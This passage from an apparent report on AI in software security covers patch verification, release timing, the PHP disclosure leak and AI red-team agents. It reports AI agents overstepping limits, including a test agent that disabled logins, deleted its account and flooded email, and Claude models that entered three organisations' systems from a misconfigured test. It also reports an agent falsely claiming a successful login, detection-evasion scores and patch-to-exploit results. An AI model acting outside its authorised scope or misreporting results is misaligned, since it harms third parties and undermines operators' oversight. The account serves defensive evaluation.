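This figure does not show how many wrong patches the judge approved. If 85% of the patches were correct, a judge that approved every patch would reach the same agreement. Using several judges may not help much. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deininger and Slany in which models agreed with one another but not with checks that ran the code.

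Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used their judges more narrowly, to check the benchmark's automatic graders, which alone produced the final scores. Each judge could build and run its own copy of the patched project. When the judges disagreed with a grader, people examined the case. Sometimes they found that the grader had accepted incomplete repairs or rejected sound ones, and the researchers corrected it. Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them instead of only inspecting them, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now.

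A formal proof could in principle go further than any of these checks. It is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program has a stated property for every input the argument covers. For the photo program, a proof could show that no caption ever makes the program write outside the reserved memory, which no number of test photographs can establish.

To keep the calculation manageable, some tools prove the property only for bounded inputs, such as files below a certain size. The choice of limit matters, because the fix that reserves more space would pass a proof limited to captions of 8,000 characters. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to state, so a program that discards every caption would still pass a proof that it never writes outside the memory. None of the AIxCC finalists included formal proof among its checks.

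Even thorough tests miss some errors. Shen and colleagues read patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis had left part of the cause in place. Developers make this mistake too. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. These rates can't establish whether agents match developers, because the PatchBench figures exclude every patch that the checks had already rejected.

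### How much a second check adds

The choice of a second check matters because a check can accept many wrong patches along with the right ones. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 600 are right, and a check passes 95% of the right patches and 25% of the 400 wrong ones. It accepts 570 right patches and 100 wrong ones, so about 15% of the accepted patches are wrong.

In general, let *q* be the share of candidates that are right, *a* the share of right patches that a check passes, and *b* the share of wrong patches that it passes. After *n* independent checks of the same quality, the share of accepted patches that are wrong is:

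(1 − q)·bⁿ / (q·aⁿ + (1 − q)·bⁿ)

Two checks are independent if a wrong patch that passes one is no more likely than any other wrong patch to pass the next. The table also shows what happens when the two checks share some or all of their blind spots.

| Checks applied | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| One check | 570 | 100 | 15% |
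| A second, independent check | 542 | 25 | 4% |
| A second check that passes 60 of the 100 remaining wrong patches | 542 | 60 | 10% |
| A second check that makes exactly the same mistakes | 570 | 100 | 15% |

A second run of the same check on the same inputs belongs in the last row. A model that reviews its own patch may come close to repeating the same check. If the agent's diagnosis is that the photo program needed more room for captions, it will probably write a test with a 5,000-character caption, and it will probably accept the same diagnosis when it reviews the patch.

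PatchBench gives a rough measure of how well variant inputs and tests of normal behaviour complement each other. Its percentages imply that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol failed 87 of the 213 tasks. The variant inputs caught 25 bad patches that the tests missed, the tests caught 48 that the variant inputs missed, and both caught the other 14. Replaying the original proof as well would have caught nothing more, because the variant inputs already included it.

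Extra checks also reject good patches. In the example, the second independent check cuts wrong patches from 100 to 25 but discards another 28 or so right ones. That is often worthwhile if the agent can easily try again, provided it does not keep trying until a wrong patch passes. With enough attempts at a flaw the agent cannot fix, one might eventually pass.

The quality of the candidate patches matters as much as the number of checks. If only 26% of them are right, as in 1Password's study, a single check of the same quality leaves about 43% of the accepted patches wrong, and two independent checks leave about 16%. Checks that work well for simple flaws, such as missing bounds checks, may therefore let through far too many bad patches for complicated ones. Teams need to measure the error rate separately for each kind of flaw by having people review a sample of the patches that passed.

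## Releasing the fix: deployment, rollback and the time attackers need

After the photo program's length check has passed its tests and the maintainer has merged it into the project's main code, the maintainer still has to build and publish a new version. Many operators then wait for the makers of their Linux distribution to package it.

The company with the photo upload service will probably try the update on a test copy first. It then installs the update on a few servers, watches for errors and complaints, and extends it to the rest if all goes well. This is called a staged release, and software makers also use it when they update users' devices directly. The company can roll the update back if something goes wrong, but attackers may have studied the fix by then.

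Together, these steps can take days or months. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report that Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates companies' computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11. They consider this fast. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found a patch for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines.

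### OpenAI's Defense Factory

In September 2026, OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* described the Defense Factory, a pipeline that runs from searching for flaws to deploying fixes. It grew out of a security sprint in which more than 250 employees worked across over 100 service areas.

Agents first list the company's systems and search them for flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, find the team responsible for the code, and write and test a patch. People review the patch and authorise its deployment.

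The agents marked 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% in a running service. OpenAI puts the false-positive rate after this step at 0.81%. Some findings the agents did not reproduce may still be real, because setting up a working copy of a service was often difficult. Teams accepted 90.6% of the findings agents assigned to them. Agents wrote all the patches, but OpenAI does not say how many of them human reviewers rejected.

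Follow-up checks then showed that some fixes teams had merged were not running on OpenAI's servers. The company now posts a comment when a check confirms a deployed fix. It has not let the system reopen cases automatically, because a failed check may only mean that the fix hasn't been deployed yet. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other companies to retest every deployed fix independently. Both documents describe the software for doing this as "proposed", so it is unclear how routinely OpenAI itself retests fixes this way.

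### What a rollback rate misses

OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, so the patches seldom caused enough trouble for anyone to withdraw them. It does not say how many fixes there were, so the figure could mean one rollback in 187 fixes or ten in about 1,900. It also does not say how long it monitored the fixes.

That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the patches worked. The earlier bad patch, which makes the photo program reserve room for 8,192 characters, handles every ordinary photograph correctly, so nobody would roll it back and the flaw would stay open. If 7% of fixes are incomplete, as in the older study of 4,080 security fixes, and 0.5% break something, the operator will withdraw 5 out of 1,000 fixes and keep about 70 that leave part of the flaw in place.

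The rate also leaves out harmful fixes that a team corrects with a second change and merged fixes that never reach a server. Some teams may keep a troublesome fix because withdrawing it would bring back the vulnerability. A more informative figure would be the share of deployed fixes that still block the original proof and its variants on the running system.

The same weakness affects the top patching ratings in the capability map by Lbath and colleagues, which rest on this pipeline.

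### What a public fix gives away

The correct fix for the photo program adds one comparison to the caption code. Anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the flaw was, and everyone who hasn't updated still has it. Finding the flaw this way is also possible when the maker publishes only compiled software, though it takes more skill.

Operators used to have some time to install a fix before attackers exploited the vulnerability. The WannaCry attack of 2017 began 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

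Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much language models speed up turning a published fix into an exploit. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 public fixes for the part of Firefox that runs websites' code. The model built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. Mozilla had published the fix behind that first exploit 18 days before the release that contained it.

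The model also produced eight exploits from 21 fixes for the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Each exploit gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, and the average cost of producing one was about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14. Operators who use these ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore be delaying some of them too long.

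The Firefox test ran one component outside the full browser, where it is easier to attack. A real attacker also has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection. But restricting Mythos does not keep the ability to develop attacks from attackers for long. Lbath and colleagues cite an October test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out.

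Open-source projects are especially exposed because they usually publish the corrected code before the finished release. For the Firefox fixes in the test, the median gap between the two was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

### How long fixes and attacks take

The table lists the main measurements, all of which are medians. Lbath and colleagues calculated them from public records, except for Verizon's figures, which GitLab (2026) quotes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

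| Interval | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 days, every year from 2016 | Within the same range |
| Report to fix, Chrome, outside reports | 50 days in 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025 | 36 to 45 days |
| Report to fix, Chrome, reports naming an AI finder | – | 16 to 26 days |
| Full remediation of a known exploited flaw, Verizon | 32 days | 43 days |
| Public record to CISA listing | 2 to 5 days, every year from 2022 | Within the same range |
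| Public record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025 | 5 days |

Vendors have kept up so far. The Zero Day Initiative gives them 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time to a fix rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, the highest in the series, but this is based on only 28 fixes over six weeks and could be chance. Chrome's developers may fix the AI-credited reports faster because those flaws are more serious or the reports include better evidence.

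Operators are doing worse. Besides the rise from 32 to 43 days, Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. The figures are Verizon's, though GitLab has a reason to draw attention to the delay because it sells tools for automating such fixes.

### Why attacks have not visibly sped up

CISA's catalogue does not show attacks following disclosures more quickly, although they should if a model can turn a fix into an exploit within hours. Among flaws listed within 90 days of their public record, the median delay has stayed at 2 to 5 days. Each year, attackers had already used 24% to 30% of these flaws by the day the record appeared.

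Mandiant's figures show a steep drop in the average time from patch to first observed attack, but most of the drop came too early for language models to have caused it. The average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. For 2025, Mandiant estimates minus 7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch.

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap between demonstrations and records. Defenders may have handled more findings, and more serious ones, without slowing down. Or attackers may not yet use these models widely, or may use them in ways the catalogues don't capture. The records can't show which explanation is correct.

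The vendors' steady fix times fit the first reading, but Verizon's figures count against it, since operators have slowed down. The CISA records may also miss a recent change, because the 2026 figure covers only vulnerabilities published up to mid-July, and GLM 5.3 came out in August. A median of a few days also has little room to fall, even if attackers begin to exploit many more flaws.

On 17 November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits. The discovery of one such tool does not establish how many attackers work this way.

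### Disclosure under strain: the PHP leak

Keeping a flaw private until a fix exists is called coordinated disclosure. Shortly before release, the maintainer may share the fix with packagers and hosting companies under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time. As Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* explains, this lets them have protections ready when the patch comes out.

The arrangement relies on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance of a second discovery within six weeks is less than 1%.

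In 2026, three parties reported the same underlying flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, within six weeks. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, the security company Calif reported it on 11 August, and OpenAI identified the same cause that day. Another security company, Wiz, reported a different way to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported another on 18 September.

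The first two reports may not have been fully independent. Calif is a partner in Patch the Planet, a programme described in OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*, and the researchers who found the flaw used an OpenAI model. Wiz's report is better evidence that separate teams now find the same flaws, although one case cannot show that this happens more often than before.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of the problem in 2024. They considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to add-ons. According to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026), the team feared releasing a wrong fix, and the work repeatedly stalled. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability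 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. Two days earlier the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, so they brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Calif then accidentally published a video of a working attack. Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, published corrected versions at 07:41 on the day of release, more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it.

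Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision, saying he had consulted several other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not only customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The timing partly supports him, because Amazon had detected demonstration exploits from about 02:00 that morning and its decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Chainguard therefore did not start the attacks, though its release may have helped more people join them.

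Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026) reports these figures and Amazon's. Yet about three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though others may still come to light. The number was low partly because the attack was harder to carry out on live systems than in a demonstration.

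Many operators could not patch quickly. About 73% of PHP installations ran versions the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware. Shared hosting customers had to wait for their provider. Version numbers were unreliable, according to ITPro, so teams struggled to confirm they were safe even after updating. Some organisations, including London's Metropolitan Police, took websites offline as a precaution.

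Linux's maintainers have gone further than bringing a release forward and now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public, Lbath and colleagues report. This makes sense if someone else using a model will soon find the same bug, because secrecy then mainly delays the defenders. But the rule also removes defenders' head start when nobody else would have found the bug for months.

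### Testing longer or releasing sooner

A simple calculation shows how faster attackers change the best time to install an update. Suppose the fix for the photo program is public and the company must decide how many days to test it. Let *t* be the number of days, *h* the daily chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw and *A* the cost of a break-in. After *t* days of testing, the update still has a chance *b(t)* of disrupting the service, at a cost of *B*. Then, as long as the chance of a break-in stays small:

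expected loss = t·h·A + b(t)·B

All the numbers in the table are illustrative. A break-in costs $2 million and a disruption costs $100,000.

| Days of testing | Chance of disruption | Expected loss if *h* = 0.01% | Expected loss if *h* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 | 2% | $2,200 | $4,000 |
| 7 | 0.5% | $1,900 | $14,500 |
| 30 | 0.3% | $6,300 | $60,300 |

With slow attackers, a week of testing is the best of these choices. When attacks become ten times as likely, the company should test for only a day, which is still better than not testing. The six additional days reduce the expected cost of disruption by $1,500, so they are worthwhile only if waiting costs less than $250 a day.

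A company can take longer to test a fix if it can block the attack in some other way, for instance by turning off captions. Similarly, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) advises users to disable one feature until the next regular release fixes a related flaw that could arise only in an unusual setup.

Testing also costs less before the fix becomes public, because attackers can't yet compare the patched code with the old version. If *h* is 0.01% during that period and 0.1% afterwards, a week of private testing costs this company an expected $1,400 in break-ins, and the same week after publication costs $14,000. The difference shrinks if the flaw leaks or someone else finds it, because *h* then rises during the private period. PHP's developers worked on their fix for ten weeks after Calif's report, and the first known attack attempt came four days before they released it.

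## Simulating attackers: how AI red-team agents work and what they show

After the photo company installs the corrected program, it doesn't know whether an attacker could get into its network. A forgotten server may still run the old version, and nobody has checked whether the company's staff would notice an intruder. The company can find out by having someone attack the network with its permission.

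### Kinds of security test

A penetration tester typically spends a week or two looking for as many weaknesses as possible in the systems within scope. A red team typically picks one goal, such as reaching the customer database, and tries to achieve it unnoticed, while only a few people at the company know about the exercise. Scripted breach simulation software replays a fixed list of known attack steps and records which ones the defences stopped or noticed.

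A scripted attack is easy to repeat, and its results are easy to compare from month to month, but it can't adapt. If the third step fails because someone has renamed a server, the software records a success for the defence, while a human attacker would look for the new name.

An AI agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, as a human tester does. This lets it carry out penetration tests and red-team simulations. Nie and colleagues consider both a natural fit for agents because they are interactive and take many steps.

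| Test | Purpose | Who chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Find weaknesses in agreed systems | A person or an AI agent |
| Red-team simulation | Pursue a goal and see whether defenders react | A person or an AI agent |
| Scripted breach simulation | Check the defences against known attack steps | Nobody, because the order is fixed |

Most published results for agents come from tests without active defenders, so they show how well agents find and exploit weaknesses but not how well defenders would have responded.

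### An authorised run, step by step

The run begins with an agreement on scope and goal. The company lists the servers the agent may touch, the hours when it may work and the actions it must avoid, such as deleting data. Without this permission, the simulated attack would usually be a crime. The goal might be to reach a harmless marker file that the company has placed beside its customer database, so the agent can prove it got that far without reading anyone's data.

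To test a web application, the two commercial agents in Carettoni and Trummer's *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms* needed web addresses, proof that the customer controlled them, test accounts, request rate limits and the source code. Rules written for people can be harder to pass on to an agent. When XBOW entered its agent in HackerOne's reward programmes, it used language models and some manual work to interpret each programme's rules. One programme still removed it because the rules banned automatic scanners, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*.

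The agent then maps the systems in scope to learn which machines respond and what software they run. At the photo company, it finds an old upload server that is missing from the company's list. Agents can follow several leads like this at once. Lin, Jones and colleagues built and tested a scaffold called ARTEMIS in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). Its supervising model starts another agent whenever a scan finds something interesting, and up to eight agents worked in parallel. One human tester in the study noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

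The agent then forms a hypothesis, for example that the old server still lacks the check on caption length. It picks a test that could disprove this, such as sending the server a photograph with a false caption length. If the server rejects the file, the agent drops the hypothesis or investigates whether something in front of the server blocked the file. If the hypothesis holds, the agent looks at what else on the network the old server can reach.

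The agent should confirm the impact without causing harm, for instance by collecting the marker file and leaving the customer records alone. It also has to make sure the attack worked. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the web server returned "OK", although the server had only sent it back to the login page. XBOW uses separate validators to catch such mistakes. Some are language models and others are ordinary programs, such as one that opens a page in a browser to check whether a harmless test script ran. XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt prefers fixed checks to relying on a language model, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

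The agent reports the route it took and what each step made possible, so the company can decide where to block that route. After the fix, the agent retries the route and variants of it. Aikido's commercial product included unlimited retests for 90 days, and XBOW's included one retest within 30 days.

An agent can do damage even within its scope. Carettoni and Trummer tested XBOW's agent on a test copy of an application, where it disabled the login method and deleted its own test account. The application also sent over 4,800 emails, its server stopped responding twice, and the reviewers later had to clear more than 4,000 entries from the database. Lin and colleagues tested a live network, so one person watched each agent while the university's IT staff watched the network, and there were three separate ways to stop a run. None of their agents left its scope, though agents elsewhere have.

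### What changes when the test runs every week

If a new weakness appears at a random time, the next yearly test is half a year away on average, and the next weekly test is half a week away. A weekly tester can be much less skilled and still find the weakness sooner. If an expert would find it in 90% of yearly tests and an agent in only 30% of weekly ones, the average delay is about 32 weeks with the expert and under three weeks with the agent. This assumes that each weekly run has an independent 30% chance of finding the weakness. If the agent always overlooks a certain kind of weakness, running it more often won't help, so a company still has a reason to keep the expert.

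Weekly testing can also be expensive. Carettoni and Trummer used the $4,000 version of each commercial product, which would cost $208,000 a year per product if run weekly. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS used $291 of model time in a 16-hour run, or about $15,000 a year at the same rate, not counting pay for the people who watched it. Someone must also check the findings, which took Carettoni and Trummer's reviewers about 18 minutes per finding for one application. A weekly report should therefore cover only findings that are new since the last run or have returned after a fix.

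Frequent tests also get staff used to attack traffic, so they may assume that every odd login is the agent and ignore a real intruder. The company can reduce this risk by having analysts treat each alert as real until someone with access to the agent's logs confirms that the agent caused it.

Running the agent on a copy of the system before release avoids damage to the live service. Waisman (2025) announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* that XBOW would now focus on customers' pre-release testing. But a copy of the new system would not contain the photo company's forgotten server, so the company still needs to test its live network.

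### Three field studies and who paid for them

The best evidence on real software and networks comes from one company's account of its own product and two outside studies.

| Source | Target | Findings confirmed | Who judged them | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, June 2025 | Many organisations' systems | 641 of 886 (72%) | The organisations | XBOW |
| Lin and colleagues, December 2025 | A live university network | 9 of 11 (82%) for the best agent | The researchers and IT staff | Stanford grant and OpenAI gift |
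| Carettoni and Trummer, May 2026 | Test copies of two web applications | Aikido 49 of 51 (96%), XBOW 31 of 32 (97%) | The researchers | Aikido |

XBOW's 72% includes 130 flaws that the recipients had fixed, 303 that they had accepted, and 208 duplicates of earlier reports. The duplicates describe real flaws that the recipients already knew about, so only 433 of the 886 reports, or 49%, described a new one. XBOW also states that the programme owners confirmed every submission, which contradicts its own count of 209 "informative" reports and 36 that did not apply. It explains that many of the informative reports concerned flaws that a programme's rules excluded.

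XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires, so the 72% measures the agent and its reviewers together. XBOW also ranked potential targets and sent the agent to the most promising ones. The result doesn't show how often the agent would find a vulnerability on a system a customer chose.

Critics in CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* thought the agent had mostly collected low-impact bugs. The recipients of its bug reports rated 296 of 885 flaws from a 90-day period high or critical, which counts against this view. But severe flaws can be easy to find, so the critics may still be right that the agent would struggle with complicated ones.

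Carettoni and Trummer, who work at the security consultancy Doyensec, chose their two applications at random from a list of 442. Reviewers checked every finding against the source code and tried to reproduce it where possible. The agents were much better at finding flaws than at rating their severity. Both gave the right severity in just over two-thirds of the confirmed cases, and when they were wrong, they usually rated the flaw too high.

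The two agents also found mostly different flaws. Only seven confirmed findings were clearly the same, so the agents found 73 distinct flaws between them. By that count, Aikido's agent missed about a third of them and XBOW's missed more than half. These shares are rough because the reviewers suspected more overlap than they had time to trace, and seven of XBOW's findings had the same cause.

Aikido paid for the study, had a say in its constraints and could decide whether to publish it, but took no part in collecting or presenting the results. Aikido says it commissioned the comparison because it expected to do well. The setup may also have favoured Aikido's agent, because XBOW's agent could use only one account per test. Carettoni and Trummer think XBOW's agent may therefore have missed some login-related flaws. Aikido's sponsorship matters less for the confirmation rates, since both agents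 scored almost the same. PentesterLab (2026), a training service for security testers, considers the trouble with logins, deleted accounts and emails more useful to readers than the ranking.

The study by Lin and colleagues is the only one of the three that compares agents with people. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, and several agents, including ARTEMIS, searched a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and counted only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's runs. They scored each valid finding for severity and technical difficulty. The better version of ARTEMIS came second with 95.2 points, behind a professional with 111.4.

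The study's abstract mentions a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 figure is for the cheaper version of ARTEMIS, which came seventh and had only 6 of its 11 findings confirmed. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings.

People and agents also missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a tool with a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to operate. But both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that none of the professionals found, because they gave up when their browsers couldn't open its page.

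The study used models from 2025, and Lin and colleagues note that it had too few participants for firm statistical conclusions. They also shortened a job that normally takes a week or two. In a longer test, an agent's speed advantage would matter less, and people would have more time to build on their findings.

### AISI's simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far AI agents get when attacking test networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in some runs. It averaged 22 steps per run, compared with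 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had also completed "Cooling Tower", a network with industrial control equipment. Two OpenAI models then solved a harder network, "Zero Energy", according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Network | Model | Runs completed |
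|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All runs that finished |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All runs that finished |

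Open-weight models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy was built to be secure and has no planted route for the attacker to find. It has separate systems for the company's ordinary work, administration and research, and its machines have automatic protection. AISI told the models only the goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just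 over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to a single fast run.

None of these networks had human defenders. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the attacker started with access to the network, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but nobody to respond to alerts. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

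AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better scaffolds or larger budgets could improve them. That floor applies to the models' ability to attack such a network, but not to a real company's risk, since alert staff might stop the same model early.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's design, makes a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, finds no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. According to Help Net Security, he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks unaided.

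A test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, gives another reason to include defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every network attack exercise, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on exercises in evading detection, barely above the older model's 51%. It also failed against fully hardened targets, so its success on Zero Energy may not carry over to every well-protected system.

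### How a simulation measures defenders

To measure its defence, the company compares its own records with the agent's log. For each of the agent's steps, it checks whether any system recorded the activity, whether an alert followed, when someone read the alert and when they acted on it. An invented run against the photo company shows why all of these times matter.

| Time | Agent's step | Alert | Analyst acts |
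|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Enters through the forgotten server | None | – |
| 09:40 | Searches for other machines | 09:42 | 14:10 |
| 11:15 | Logs in to a file server | None | – |
| 12:30 | Reaches the marker file | 12:31 | 14:10 |

The company's software detected half of the agent's steps, each within two minutes. The first alert came nearly three hours before the agent reached its goal, but nobody was watching the queue. The analyst acted an hour and forty minutes after the agent had succeeded.

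The company then shuts down the forgotten server, sends alerts about network searches straight to the analyst on duty, and adds an alert for unusual logins to the file server. For the next run, it gives the agent access to a different machine inside the network, because the old way in is gone and the company still wants to test the later steps. If the analyst disconnects that machine within half an hour of the first alert, the changes have worked, at least against this agent. The route should vary from run to run, or the company may only learn to recognise one test.

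AISI did something similar with its own research platform in July 2026. It ran agents from several developers against a test copy with the same detection systems and defences as the live platform. All the models found something worth fixing. AISI also reports that one basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, which showed that AISI could not rely on that product to detect agents.

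A simulated attack tests defenders only if they respond as they normally would. In the university study by Lin and colleagues, the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the study can't show whether ARTEMIS would have got through the university's defences. Noisy agents are also easy to detect, so staff who catch one that sends thousands of emails may still miss a patient human attacker who sends none.

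### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a route existed under the test conditions, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the system is secure, because the agent may have missed a route.

If each run finds an existing attack route with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, a single run misses it 70% of the time, but ten runs all miss it only 2.8% of the time, so ten clean runs would be fairly reassuring.

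Runs of the same model are not independent, however, because the model brings the same blind spots to each one. Let *u* be the share of possible routes that it can never find, and let *p* remain the average chance that one run finds a route. Then:

chance that all runs miss = u + (1 − u)·(1 − p/(1 − u))ⁿ

The first term covers routes the model can never find, and the second covers routes it can find but misses by chance. In every row of the table, a single run finds the route 30% of the time.

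| Routes the model can never find | Chance per run of finding another route | One run misses | Ten runs all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 33% | 70% | 12% |
| 20% | 37.5% | 70% | 21% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |

A success rate of 30% therefore doesn't show how much assurance ten clean runs provide. With a blind spot of 20%, ten runs are about seven times as likely to miss a route as the simple calculation suggests. Using a second model can help more than repeating the first. Splitting the ten runs equally between two models with unrelated 20% blind spots reduces the chance of missing the route from 21% to about 8%. The small overlap between Aikido's and XBOW's findings suggests that different agents look in different places, but it doesn't show that their blind spots are completely unrelated.

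In its first test, Mythos Preview completed the route in three of ten runs, a measured success rate of 30%. The other seven failed even though AISI had planted the route. The rate is uncertain because there were only ten runs. A model whose true chance of success was anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly succeed three times in ten, and at 7%, another ten runs would all fail about half the time.

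GPT-5.6 Sol's record on Zero Energy is a stronger warning, because it failed every run on a network that two later models got through in every run they finished. Anyone who had tested the network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail. A clean result can also go out of date as attackers get better models, even if the network stays the same. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, and the NCSC advises organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier.

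In the study by Lin and colleagues, three agents reported no flaws on a network where the professionals found 49. Claude Code and another agent refused the task, and the third stalled while mapping the network. ARTEMIS missed four flaws that people had found, but it found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints. It had missed them mostly because it didn't know where to look.

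As with a clean code scan, the company therefore needs a record of what the agent tried and why it stopped. Planting known weaknesses in a test copy can also show what the agent misses. If ten runs find 16 of 20 planted weaknesses but all miss the same four, the agent probably can't find weaknesses like those four. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so the test may overestimate how many the agent would catch.

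A failed attack is much better evidence that a route is closed when the same attack worked before. If the agent got in through the upload server in nine of ten runs before the fix and in none of ten afterwards, the fix very probably closed that route, provided nothing else changed and the agent tried it in every run.

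## Keeping security agents within their authority

The photo company now has one agent that searches its code for flaws, another that writes fixes and a third that attacks its network. The company chose them because they are good at finding ways into systems, and together they hold keys to the code repository, passwords for test accounts and network access to the upload servers. They also spend much of their time reading text that strangers can write, such as bug reports, outside code and server logs.

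An ordinary scanner may also hold credentials, but an agent chooses its own steps, so a mistake or a malicious instruction can lead to actions that nobody planned. Nie and colleagues conclude from their review that researchers have built security agents that can act, but not yet agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour.

### Acting outside the scope

An agent can leave its scope without any attacker being involved. Developers and testers disclosed several such cases in 2026:

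- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations from a misconfigured test environment run by its partner Irregular, and Anthropic now requires such tests to run without internet access by default.
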